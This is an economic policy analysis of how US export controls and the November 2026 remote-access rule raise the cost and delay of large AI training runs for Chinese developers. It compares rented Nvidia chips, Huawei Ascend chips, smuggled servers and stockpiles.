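The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November goes much further and requires a licence once the chips serving Chinese companies reach a combined performance score of 12 million. The score counts the B300's very fast FP4 arithmetic, which gives each chip about 56,000 points, so about 214 B300s reach the limit. One provider at that limit would take more than nine years to complete the reference run. A developer that wanted 8,000 chips without any licence would have to rent from 38 unrelated providers, which is impractical for a single training run.

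If existing providers keep serving their Chinese customers until the licence deadline of 17 February 2027, a developer that already had 1,000 B300 servers abroad on 19 November could almost finish the reference run by then. New deals have become much harder to sign. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot dropped its plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the week Washington announced the rule. At Liquid Compute's late-November price, $150 million would buy about 21 million B300-hours, slightly more than the reference run needs.

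Malaysia has also told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply with the change (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The Business Times reported that banks were pressing data-centre clients for proof of who uses their chips. Providers therefore have reasons to refuse Chinese customers even where they might get a licence.

### Rents after the rule

The rule raised rents inside China and lowered them elsewhere. Outside China, the B300's price on Liquid Compute's index fell 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November. EconoTimes's B300 price fell 5.7 per cent but was about 50 per cent higher than Liquid Compute's, so mixing the two indexes would distort any premium calculated from them.

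B300 rents inside China have risen almost 10 per cent since mid-November, while rents abroad have fallen on Liquid Compute's index. Together, these changes widened the gap between Chinese and foreign rents by about 18 per cent in roughly five weeks, though rents abroad had begun to fall before the rule.

Whether foreign rents keep falling depends on spare capacity. Liquid Compute's chief executive expects them to fall further. But Stan cites a report in Taiwan's China Times that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, which suggests that the chips released by Chinese customers will not stay idle for long.

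A developer that had planned to rent abroad would pay much more to rent inside China. The reference run would cost about $73 million abroad on a five-year contract at Sharon AI's rate. At the rent in the disputed Moonshot documents, the same run inside China would cost $102 million on a five-year term or $170 million on a three-year term.

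## Chinese-made chips

A developer that cannot import or rent Nvidia chips can buy Chinese ones, which need no American export licence and no approval from Chinese customs. Huawei makes most of them. On paper, the reference run costs about twice as much on Huawei's Ascend 910C as on Nvidia B300s, but Huawei clusters lose more time to faults and waiting, so the run probably costs about three and a half times as much. Supply is a tighter limit than price, because Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

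### The cost on paper

IFP calculated that the H200 is about 32 per cent faster than the 910C and gives about 16 per cent more computing speed per dollar. The per-dollar figure covers only the price of the chip.

Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the 910C at 752 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 29 billion operations a second per dollar, which implies a price of about $26,000. The chip has no FP8 mode, so the like-for-like comparison is with the B300's FP16 speed of about 2,250 trillion. IFP's formula then gives:

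- Servers: if the rest of the machine costs $106,000, as for the B300, an eight-chip 910C server costs about $314,000 and performs 6 petaFLOP a second. That is 1.77 times the B300's price per unit of speed. Multiplied by 0.71, it is 1.26.
- Networking: matching one B300 takes 2,250 ÷ 752 = 3.0 chips. Multiplied by 0.19, that is 0.57.
- Energy: Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's large CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. A 910C therefore uses about 2.3 times the B300's energy per FLOP. Multiplied by 0.10, that is 0.23.

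The total for the 910C is 2.06, a premium of 106 per cent. On the same basis, the total for the H200 is 1.61, using the price of about $29,600 implied by IFP's comparison. A training run on 910Cs would therefore cost about 27 per cent more than one on H200s.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides a rough check on the formula's result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, from a mix of 910Cs and older 910Bs, and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. That is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $37,000 for B300 servers and their network at IFP's prices. The ratio of 2.1 is close to the formula's, though the Horinger figure probably also includes buildings.

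The newest Huawei chip on sale in 2026 is the Ascend 950. Its successor, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR suits the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, and the 950DT has 2.5 times its memory bandwidth. Both can do 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, about half as many as an H100.

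The 950 has a lower performance score than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI explains that Huawei shrank the chip's two pieces of silicon from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres each, probably because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect. But the 950 can calculate in FP8, which helps developers such as DeepSeek that train mostly in that format.

Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a more recent Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), up 20 to 50 per cent in two months. The table shows the formula's results for both prices, assuming a 950DT draws as much power as a 910C.

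| Chip | Chip price | Chips for the reference run in 92 days | Relative cost (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $53,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | about $29,600 | 18,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C, if both chips train in FP16 | about $26,000 | 24,000 | 2.1 |
| Ascend 910C, if the B300 trains in FP8 | about $26,000 | 48,000 | 4.1 |
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's price | $20,000 | 36,000 | 2.8 |
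| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 quote | $37,255 | 36,000 | 3.6 |

A developer that trains in 16-bit formats would therefore do better with the older 910C. Once unrestricted developers train in FP8, the 910C costs about four times as much as the B300, and the 950DT is the cheaper Huawei chip.

Large customers may pay much less than these prices. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year. That averages $8,000 for each of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make, and at that price the 910C's premium on paper would be about 50 per cent. But Huawei may keep many chips for its own cloud business or make fewer than Epoch AI expects, and either would raise the average price of the chips it sells.

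### Why the gap widens in use

The 910C's rated FP16 speed is 76 per cent of the H100's. In DeepSeek's tests it reached about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman. The difference comes mainly from software and the links between chips.

Most AI researchers use Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, by default, and Nvidia has been correcting them for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much newer, and developers often complain that it crashes and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their training code.

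*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how a team got two large models running on a system with only 16 Ascend 910 chips. The team patched the source code twelve times, switched off several features that would have made the models faster, and built extra software to cope with recurring faults in the chips. The team was only running finished models, and faults are more disruptive in training, because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks and one failure can stop them all.

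**Networking.** Each 910C can send about 400 gigabytes a second to other chips, compared with 900 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips at full speed, with 384 in a CloudMatrix system and 72 in Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks. Its next system is due to join 8,192 chips, but Epoch AI points out that traffic between distant chips will cross shared and possibly congested links. Performance will depend heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

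**Utilisation.** The best published record comes from Huawei itself. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Its first attempts, on 4,000 chips, used 18.9 per cent of the hardware's maximum speed. Huawei's engineers then made several changes:

- They separated the traffic inside each server from the traffic between servers, and scheduled both to overlap with computation.
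- They moved some intermediate results out of the chips' limited memory and fetched them back when needed.
- They moved experts between chips during training to even out the load.
- They simulated about 10,000 model designs and chose one that suited the hardware. The Ascend has a lot of computing power for its memory and network speed, so they favoured a model with wide layers.

Utilisation rose to 30.0 per cent. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that many of the same changes raised utilisation on a smaller model by 35 per cent in relative terms.

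DeepSeek reached about 39 per cent of the H800's peak FP16 speed with a model of similar size. At 30 per cent, a run needs 1.3 times as many chip-hours for the same work. The gap appears wider in tokens processed, with Pangu's cluster handling about 240 a second per chip and DeepSeek's about 1,540. An H800 is only 2.6 times as fast in FP16 as the 910B, the chip Huawei used for its simulations. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from DeepSeek's use of FP8, which the 910B does not support.

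Utilisation figures usually leave out the time a cluster spends recovering from failures. For a large Ascend cluster, Cunningham assumes that only 40 to 75 per cent of elapsed time goes into useful progress. The next table adds these losses to the 910C's cost on paper but includes none for the Nvidia cluster, which slightly overstates the gap.

| Assumptions about the Huawei cluster | 910Cs to match one B300 | Relative cost | Premium |
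|---|---|---|---|
| Same utilisation as Nvidia's | 3.0 | 2.1 | 106% |
| 30% utilisation against 39% | 3.9 | 2.7 | about 170% |
| Also productive 75% of the time | 5.2 | 3.6 | about 260% |
| Also productive 40% of the time | 9.7 | 6.7 | about 570% |

Cunningham's own estimate is that one B300-class chip does as much training as eight to ten 910Cs or 950DTs, which is near the bottom of the table. The third row is a better guide for an experienced team in 2026, because at least one Chinese company has finished a much larger run than Pangu without serious interruptions.

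The 950DT's price may have risen by half in two months. If the 910C's price has risen by the same proportion since 2025, the premium in the third row would be about 330 per cent. At dealers' prices in late November, the premium for smuggled B300s was 320 to 370 per cent, so the two options would now cost a mainland buyer without an H200 allocation about the same.

### Failed and finished runs

DeepSeek is the best-known company to have tried and failed to train a large model on Huawei chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged it to move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released its R1 model that January. The company had persistent technical problems training R2, the successor. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says that DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with a team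 of Huawei engineers on site. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) cites the Financial Times's sources, who blamed unstable chips, slower links between them and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the attempt delayed its next model.

DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at getting the most out of limited hardware, so their failure is strong evidence that Ascend chips were hard to train on in 2025. The table leaves out the cost of such failures. If a developer abandons a run halfway and starts again, the bill rises by 50 per cent. Companies tend to publish utilisation only for successful runs, so the published figures make Ascend clusters look better than they are.

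Other developers have succeeded in training models on Chinese chips. Reports in January 2024 described iFlytek's Spark 3.5 as the first language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The largest example so far is LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* reports that training took "millions of accelerator-days" on more than 35 trillion tokens, and that the company never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

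According to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*, Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan has not said which ones. Cunningham argues that they were Huawei's 910B or something similar, because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800. xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that many observers had inferred the 910C, partly from a figure of 64 gigabytes of memory per piece of silicon. The memory evidence could fit either chip, since a 910C consists of two such pieces. If Meituan used 910Cs and counted each piece as a chip, it had half as many 910Cs as the reported figure, or more than 25,000.

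Cunningham estimates that training Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the reference run, and about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. At that rate, the reference run would take the same cluster about eleven months. Meituan has shown that a Chinese company can finish a large run on Chinese chips, but it has not published its utilisation or the time it lost to failures.

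The evidence on which chips trained DeepSeek's V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, is mixed. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training. An unnamed American official said that the company had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*. These statements can both be true, because training has several stages. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds that this many Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its later-stage training, where the model mostly generates text, but that there is no proof that Huawei chips did the main training run.

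### Why supply matters more than price

At reported rents, renting old Huawei chips adds much less to the cost of training than buying new 910Cs. The reference run would have cost about $140 million to $230 million on 910Bs at the July 2026 rents reported by Shanghai Metals Market, using the chip-days implied by Cunningham's estimate. It would have cost roughly $120 million on B300s outside China that month, so the premium was about 20 to 95 per cent. But the reported 910B rents were for single servers, and the run would need 50,000 chips in one place for most of a year.

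Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent across the range of Epoch AI's estimates.

About half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which it designed for inference, and about 430,000 are 910Cs. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs. Given the losses in the third row of the table, finishing the reference run as quickly as 8,000 B300s would take about 62,000 950DTs, almost a fifth of the year's output of that chip. Companies also want 950DTs to serve their users. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

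Other Chinese chip companies add some capacity. Cunningham cites an estimate that Cambricon shipped 142,000 AI chips in 2025. But each company uses its own software and links between chips, so a developer cannot easily combine different companies' chips in one training run.

American controls on other parts of the supply chain explain much of the shortage, including those on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted exports in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese producers that are only starting to make it in volume. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much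 memory as Chinese factories could supply, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

The controls also cover the machines that print circuits on silicon. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced ones. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips SMIC made on an older process worked, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia. At that rate, SMIC pays to make more than two chips for each one that works.

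Huawei avoided part of this problem for a while by buying roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024. Many 910Cs contain processors cut from those wafers, so the 910C's price may understate what a similar chip would cost if SMIC made all of it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached similar figures by a different method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, comparing the two companies' published plans. He assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, twice his median estimate. Even so, Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire wants to keep the controls, so he has reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But Huawei's own plans are consistent with his projection, since its next chips double in speed each generation while Nvidia's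 improve faster.

Huawei may benefit from the experience its customers gain. Epoch AI describes how shortages push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, where they find faults that Huawei can then fix, much as Nvidia improved CUDA by working with its largest customers. Better software raised Pangu's utilisation from 18.9 to 30.0 per cent on the same chips. Further gains would reduce the premium from wasted time, but the chips would still be slower and the shortage would remain.

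### Who pays for the difference

The Chinese government pays part of the extra cost in several ways:

- **Investment in chipmakers.** SMIC receives substantial state money, which helps it to sell chips despite its high failure rate. A new national venture fund of about $138 billion covers AI and semiconductors among other technologies, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*.
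- **Purchasing rules.** IFP describes procurement mandates and restrictions on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, which guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers. Cambricon went from a loss to a record profit of $144 million in the first half of 2025, after Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese technology, as Yeo and Li (2025) report in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek*.
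- **Public computing capacity.** Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes a national programme called East Data West Compute, which aimed to raise the country's total computing capacity to 300 exaFLOP (300 million trillion operations) a second in 32-bit arithmetic in 2025. It steers data centres towards western regions, where electricity is cheaper.

Energy makes up about 11 per cent of the cost of a run on 910Cs, so if a local government halved the price of electricity, the developer's premium on paper would fall only from 106 to about 95 per cent.

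Subsidies shift part of the cost to the state but don't change the premium. The reference run would cost about $210 million on 910Cs, 3.6 times the $59 million it costs on owned B300s. With a $100 million subsidy, the developer would pay about $110 million.

Purchasing rules can even raise the total cost. A developer that could have used H200s but has to use 910Cs pays more than twice as much for the same training run. The rules also increase demand for a limited supply of chips, which helps Huawei raise its prices.

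Chip supply is a harder problem for the Chinese government than money. IFP assumed that Beijing might spend up to $15 billion on subsidies for H200 purchases. The same sum would cover the extra cost of about 100 reference runs on 910Cs, but Huawei's entire 2026 output of that chip would be enough for only about ten runs at a time if each took about three months.

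## Stockpiling ahead of new restrictions

A developer that bought enough chips before a rule took effect does not need smuggled or Huawei chips, at least for a time. Four Chinese internet companies ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery in 2023, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion of H20s before April 2025. Buying early adds little cost if the developer uses the chips immediately. Storing a chip normally costs its owner more than a quarter of its price in the first year, although in 2026 rents for old Nvidia chips rose and early buyers made money instead.

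### Notice and delivery

Buying early works only if buyers expect a rule and the seller can deliver before it takes effect. The October 2023 rule gave 30 days' notice, and Chinese companies had feared such a rule since the summer. The rule of 19 November 2026 lets shipments already in transit that day arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of findings by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. This does not help companies that decided to buy after reading the rule.

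Developers that rent computing time abroad cannot stockpile it, so they can use the 90 days before the licence deadline only by starting their training runs sooner.

The cost of buying early depends on whether a company installs the chips or stores them. If it installs them straight away, it pays the normal price and bears the same depreciation as any other owner, but spends the money sooner than planned. Stored chips earn nothing while better ones come onto the market. Order figures include both installed and stored chips, so they overstate how many companies were holding in reserve.

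### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* (2023) divides this into $1 billion for 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion for 2024. ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia chips and ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024 for about $700 million, or about $10,000 each. The companies feared that Washington would ban the A800 too, and a Baidu employee told the newspaper that Baidu could not train any large language model without Nvidia's chips.

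Some of this was ordinary buying. Nvidia told the Chinese business news service Yicai that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months ahead (Qian 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia had an interest in playing down any rush to beat the rules, but less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, American companies were also ordering all the chips they could get.

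Most of the orders came too late. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had filled its 2023 orders from China by the end of October and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the rule began in mid-November. But Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied the rule to its chips immediately, including the A800 and H800. By then, Chinese orders for 2024 exceeded $5 billion. If both reports are right, only about a sixth of the money went on chips that arrived in time, not counting any 2024 orders Nvidia managed to ship early. ByteDance's 70,000 A800s were due in 2024, so it probably received few of them.

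In November 2023, Tencent and Baidu said that the chips they already had would last. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the company had been the first to order H800s and had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan model. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that Baidu's reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie model for one to two years. Both were reassuring investors, and neither said how large the next models would be. Tencent later rented Blackwell chips in Japan, which suggests that its own stock was no longer enough.

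The A800 performs 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, the same as the A100. At the 39 per cent utilisation that DeepSeek measured on its H800s in that format, 100,000 A800s would finish the reference run in about 95 days. But four companies shared the chips, and a company with a quarter of them would need just over a year for the same run.

### The H20 purchases before April 2025

H20 buyers had no formal notice before the American government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the chip needed an export licence. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 27 April show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement and a further $2.5 billion of chips that it could not ship. Epoch AI estimates that imports since the chip's launch in 2024 were worth almost $18 billion, so about a quarter arrived in roughly the last ten weeks before the requirement.

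That pace was well above the previous year's average, partly because buyers feared a ban and partly because many Chinese companies wanted chips to run DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January. Most of the H20s bought that spring were therefore probably put to use right away.

The stockpile came to about 1.5 million chips, bought at more than three times the normal price for their computing speed. Tencent told investors in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. The stockpile had to last longer than the American ban because Chinese officials discouraged new purchases after the ban ended.

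### What it costs to store a chip

Suppose that price-performance improves by a share g each year. After t years the same money buys (1 + g)^t times as much computing speed, so a chip bought at the start has lost this share of its value:

value lost = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g)^t

At 30 per cent a year, the loss is 23 per cent after one year and 41 per cent after two. The buyer has also tied up money. At an interest rate r, the total holding cost, as a share of the purchase price, is:

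holding cost = (1 + r)^t − 1 ÷ (1 + g)^t

With interest at 5 per cent, that is 28 per cent after one year and 51 per cent after two.

Expressing the holding cost as a markup makes storage comparable with smuggling. A buyer who stores a server for t years has in effect paid (1 + r)^t × (1 + g)^t times what the same speed would cost at the end of those years. The table puts that markup into the formula used for smuggled servers.

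| Years in storage | Value lost, g = 30% | Equivalent markup | Premium on a run | Premium if g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.37 | 26% | 11% |
| 2 | 41% | 1.86 | 61% | 24% |
| 3 | 54% | 2.54 | 110% | 38% |

These premiums are slight underestimates, because older chips also need more cables and electricity to do the same work. Even so, a server stored for two years would have been about as good value as a smuggled B300 in April 2026, when the markup was 1.9, and much better value than a smuggled B300 in November.

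The right value of g depends on the number format. ByteDance paid about $32,000 per petaFLOP/s of FP16 performance for the A800s it ordered in 2023. By late 2025, a B300 cost about $23,600 per petaFLOP/s in the same format, an improvement of about 15 per cent a year. A developer that moved from FP16 on the A800 to FP8 on the B300 gained more than 50 per cent a year. A rate of 30 per cent is a fair middle value for a developer partway through that change.

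Leaving chips idle costs even more than their ageing. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites the computing exchange Ornn for a September rent of $4.56 an hour for the H200. At that price, an H200 rented out for 80 per cent of a year would earn about $32,000. That is slightly more than the price of the bare chip and more than half the roughly $56,000 per chip of a complete H200 server, if the server costs $450,000. A company with spare chips is therefore better off renting them out until it needs them, unless it has nowhere to plug them in.

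The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are in that position. If there are 600,000 of them, the bare chips cost roughly $18 billion at about $30,000 each, and a year in storage would cost their owners about $5 billion at the rates above. If the number is nearer 100,000, a year in storage would cost about $800 million. The owners are waiting for Beijing to let the chips in and did not plan to build a stockpile.

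### Why early buyers gained in 2026

The formula assumes that computing gets cheaper, but in 2026 it became more expensive. Some Hopper leases were renewed at up to twice the original price. 王 and 谭 report that Colette Kress said on Nvidia's 17 November earnings call that B300 rents had risen more than 60 per cent since the chip's launch. Prices rose even though supply was growing fast. Nvidia reported the same day that its data-centre revenue had risen 110 per cent in a year.

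Most data from other sources show a smaller rise in Hopper rents than a doubling:

- Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) puts the increase in H100 rents at nearly 60 per cent in the year to November.
- Ornn's September rent for the H200 was 62 per cent above the $2.82 an hour in IFP's data from late 2025.
- 华商网's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) relays a much larger figure from the American venture capital firm a16z, a rise of 143 per cent in H200 rents between January and October.

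A 143 per cent rise from IFP's price would have taken the H200 to about $6.85 an hour. That is more than Ornn's September rent for the newer B200, so a gain of around 60 per cent is more believable. On that estimate, g in the formula is about minus 37 per cent, and a chip stored for the year gained 60 per cent in value, whereas the usual assumption gives a loss of 23 per cent.

The gain depended on timing. According to a16z, H100 and B200 rents fell in the first quarter to about 23 per cent below their January level before recovering in April and May. Parameter reported that by Nvidia's May earnings call, H100 rents were 20 per cent higher than in January and A100 rents almost 15 per cent higher. Ornn's H100 price then moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 an hour within a month. Owners who locked in long contracts avoided these swings. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging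 AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has leased out A100s until 2029, nine years after it began using them.

Chip owners in China gained even more. James reports that the price of a server with eight A100s roughly tripled there between late 2025 and June, and cites a Financial Times survey showing that rents in China had caught up with or passed American ones. The controls, together with Beijing's block on H200 imports, made chips already in the country scarce, which raised the value of the stocks that companies had built up to protect themselves.

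Training was still costly for companies that had stockpiled chips. Because the chips were rising in value, these companies lost nothing on the hardware and profited as its owners. But by using the chips for training, they gave up the rent another company would have paid, which in China was now at least as high as in the United States. Developers that owned no chips faced the full premium.

The rise in rents may also be ending outside China. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips by about 29 per cent. Some analysts quoted by Sing Tao Daily think tighter credit explains part of the rise in H100 rents, because it makes new chips harder to buy. If so, rents could fall when borrowing gets easier.

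Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Large cloud companies put Rubin into service in about a month, half the time they needed for Nvidia's previous system. As newer chips become easier to get, older ones should lose value as they normally do, so a Chinese company that stockpiles chips in December 2026 can't count on repeating the past year's gains.

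### How long a stock lasts as training runs grow

A stockpile postpones the premium for as long as it can do the work. Once a run outgrows it, the developer has to get the remaining chips by another route:

premium = (1 − share of the run covered by the stock) × premium on the other chips

The reference run takes 92 days on 8,000 B300s. If a developer already owns 4,000 of them and buys the rest from smugglers at a 320 per cent premium, its premium on the whole run is 160 per cent. If its next run is four times as large and has to finish in the same time, its original 4,000 chips cover only an eighth of the work, and the premium rises to 280 per cent.

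If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, doubling a stock of chips makes it last only six months longer, and a stock ten times as large lasts about 20 months longer. A company with 25,000 of the A800s ordered in 2023 could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 38 days, but would need more than ten years for 10^27 FLOP. More efficient training methods make a stock last longer, unless the developer uses the saved compute to train a larger model.

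China as a whole already has a large stock. According to SemiAnalysis data relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. At the power draw of H200 or B300 servers, that is about 1.2 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or fewer if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. The reference run needs the equivalent of about 18,000 H100s for three months. But many owners hold these chips and use a large share of them to serve customers, so a company without its own stock would still have to outbid them.

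Tang and Tran describe H200 imports as a possible "temporary bridge" while Chinese chipmakers expand. Any stockpile could serve the same purpose, but only if Chinese chips are plentiful by the time it runs out. A two-year stockpile bought in 2026 would run out in 2028, when Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

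## How controls delay a training run

A developer that has used up its chip stockpile may wait months to gather enough chips, train for longer on a smaller cluster, or repeat work when unfamiliar hardware fails. Spending more can shorten training fairly easily, but it helps less with slow deliveries and least with failed runs. The largest estimate so far comes from people familiar with Moonshot, who say the company would need at least six more months for each major model if it lost all the chips it rents abroad.

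### Running for longer on fewer chips

The reference run needs about 2.2 million server-hours, so its length depends on how many servers share the work:

days = 2.2 million ÷ (number of servers × 24)

Finishing the training run in 90 days would require about 1,020 B300 servers, or roughly 8,200 chips. On 32 servers, the number in the disputed Moonshot contract, it would take about 7.9 years.

| B300 servers | Chips | Time for the reference run |
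|---|---|---|
| 32 | 256 | 7.9 years |
| 128 | 1,024 | 2 years |
| 510 | 4,080 | 180 days |
| 1,020 | 8,160 | 90 days |
| 2,040 | 16,320 | 45 days |

The table uses an assumed utilisation of 35 per cent for every cluster size. In practice, larger clusters lose more time to faults and to exchanging data, so doubling the servers cuts training time by a little less than half.

A developer that can find enough servers to rent can train faster at almost no extra cost. Renting 2,040 servers for 45 days costs $127 million at Liquid Compute's late-November price, the same as renting 1,020 for 90 days, because both use the same number of server-hours. According to Pilz and colleagues, xAI's Colossus, one of the largest American clusters, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, enough to complete the reference run in about eight days.

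Cutting the run from 90 days to 45 would take another 1,020 servers, which would cost about $560 million in the United States and $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion at Shenzhen dealers' late-November prices. A mainland developer that had to buy the servers could use or sell them afterwards, but it would lose a lot of money if the markup fell in the meantime.

Many companies would train a smaller model instead, which is also a form of delay. On a fixed budget, a premium of 45 per cent shrinks the run by a factor of 1.45, and a premium of 320 per cent shrinks it by a factor of 4.2. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so the shortfall converts into time:

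delay in years = ln(1 + premium) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

With training compute growing fourfold a year, the 45 per cent premium on H200s puts a developer about three months behind the trend, and the 320 per cent premium on smuggled B300s puts it about a year behind. A larger budget can close either gap if enough chips are available to buy.

Starting a very long run makes little sense in any case, because training methods improve while it is under way. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that computing efficiency in training and inference was doubling every year, as Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reported. At that rate, a developer that waits w years to start a run that would take T years today gets an equally good model after this many years:

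total time = w + T ÷ 2^w

Waiting shortens the total time whenever T is more than about 1.4 years. With 32 servers, the fastest plan is to wait almost two and a half years and then train for about 17 months, which takes 3.9 years in total instead of 7.9. The same reasoning applies to a foreign data centre that stays below the remote-access rule's licence threshold, where the reference run would take more than nine years on B300s.

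### Gathering enough chips

Buyers can shorten the wait for chips by paying more. In September 2026 a B300 server in stock in Shenzhen cost at least 45 per cent more than one promised in four to eight weeks, although part of the difference was for avoiding the risk that the seller would break the contract. For 1,020 servers, the extra cost is more than $700 million.

Dealers probably could not fill an order of that size at any price. Suppliers on one smuggling route wanted orders of at least 128 servers, and eight such orders would cover the reference run. If all eight arrived on time, gathering the chips would take one to two months. But dealers said in 2024 that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the run would take 28 to 41 orders of that size. A buyer with ten orders under way at once would need three to nine months.

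The delay that the controls cause is only the difference between how long restricted and unrestricted buyers wait. Unrestricted buyers reportedly wait 26 to 40 weeks for new B300s, so a Chinese company willing to pay Shenzhen prices might even receive its servers before an American company that ordered new ones on the same day. But the American company can rent while it waits, which is now much harder for the Chinese company.

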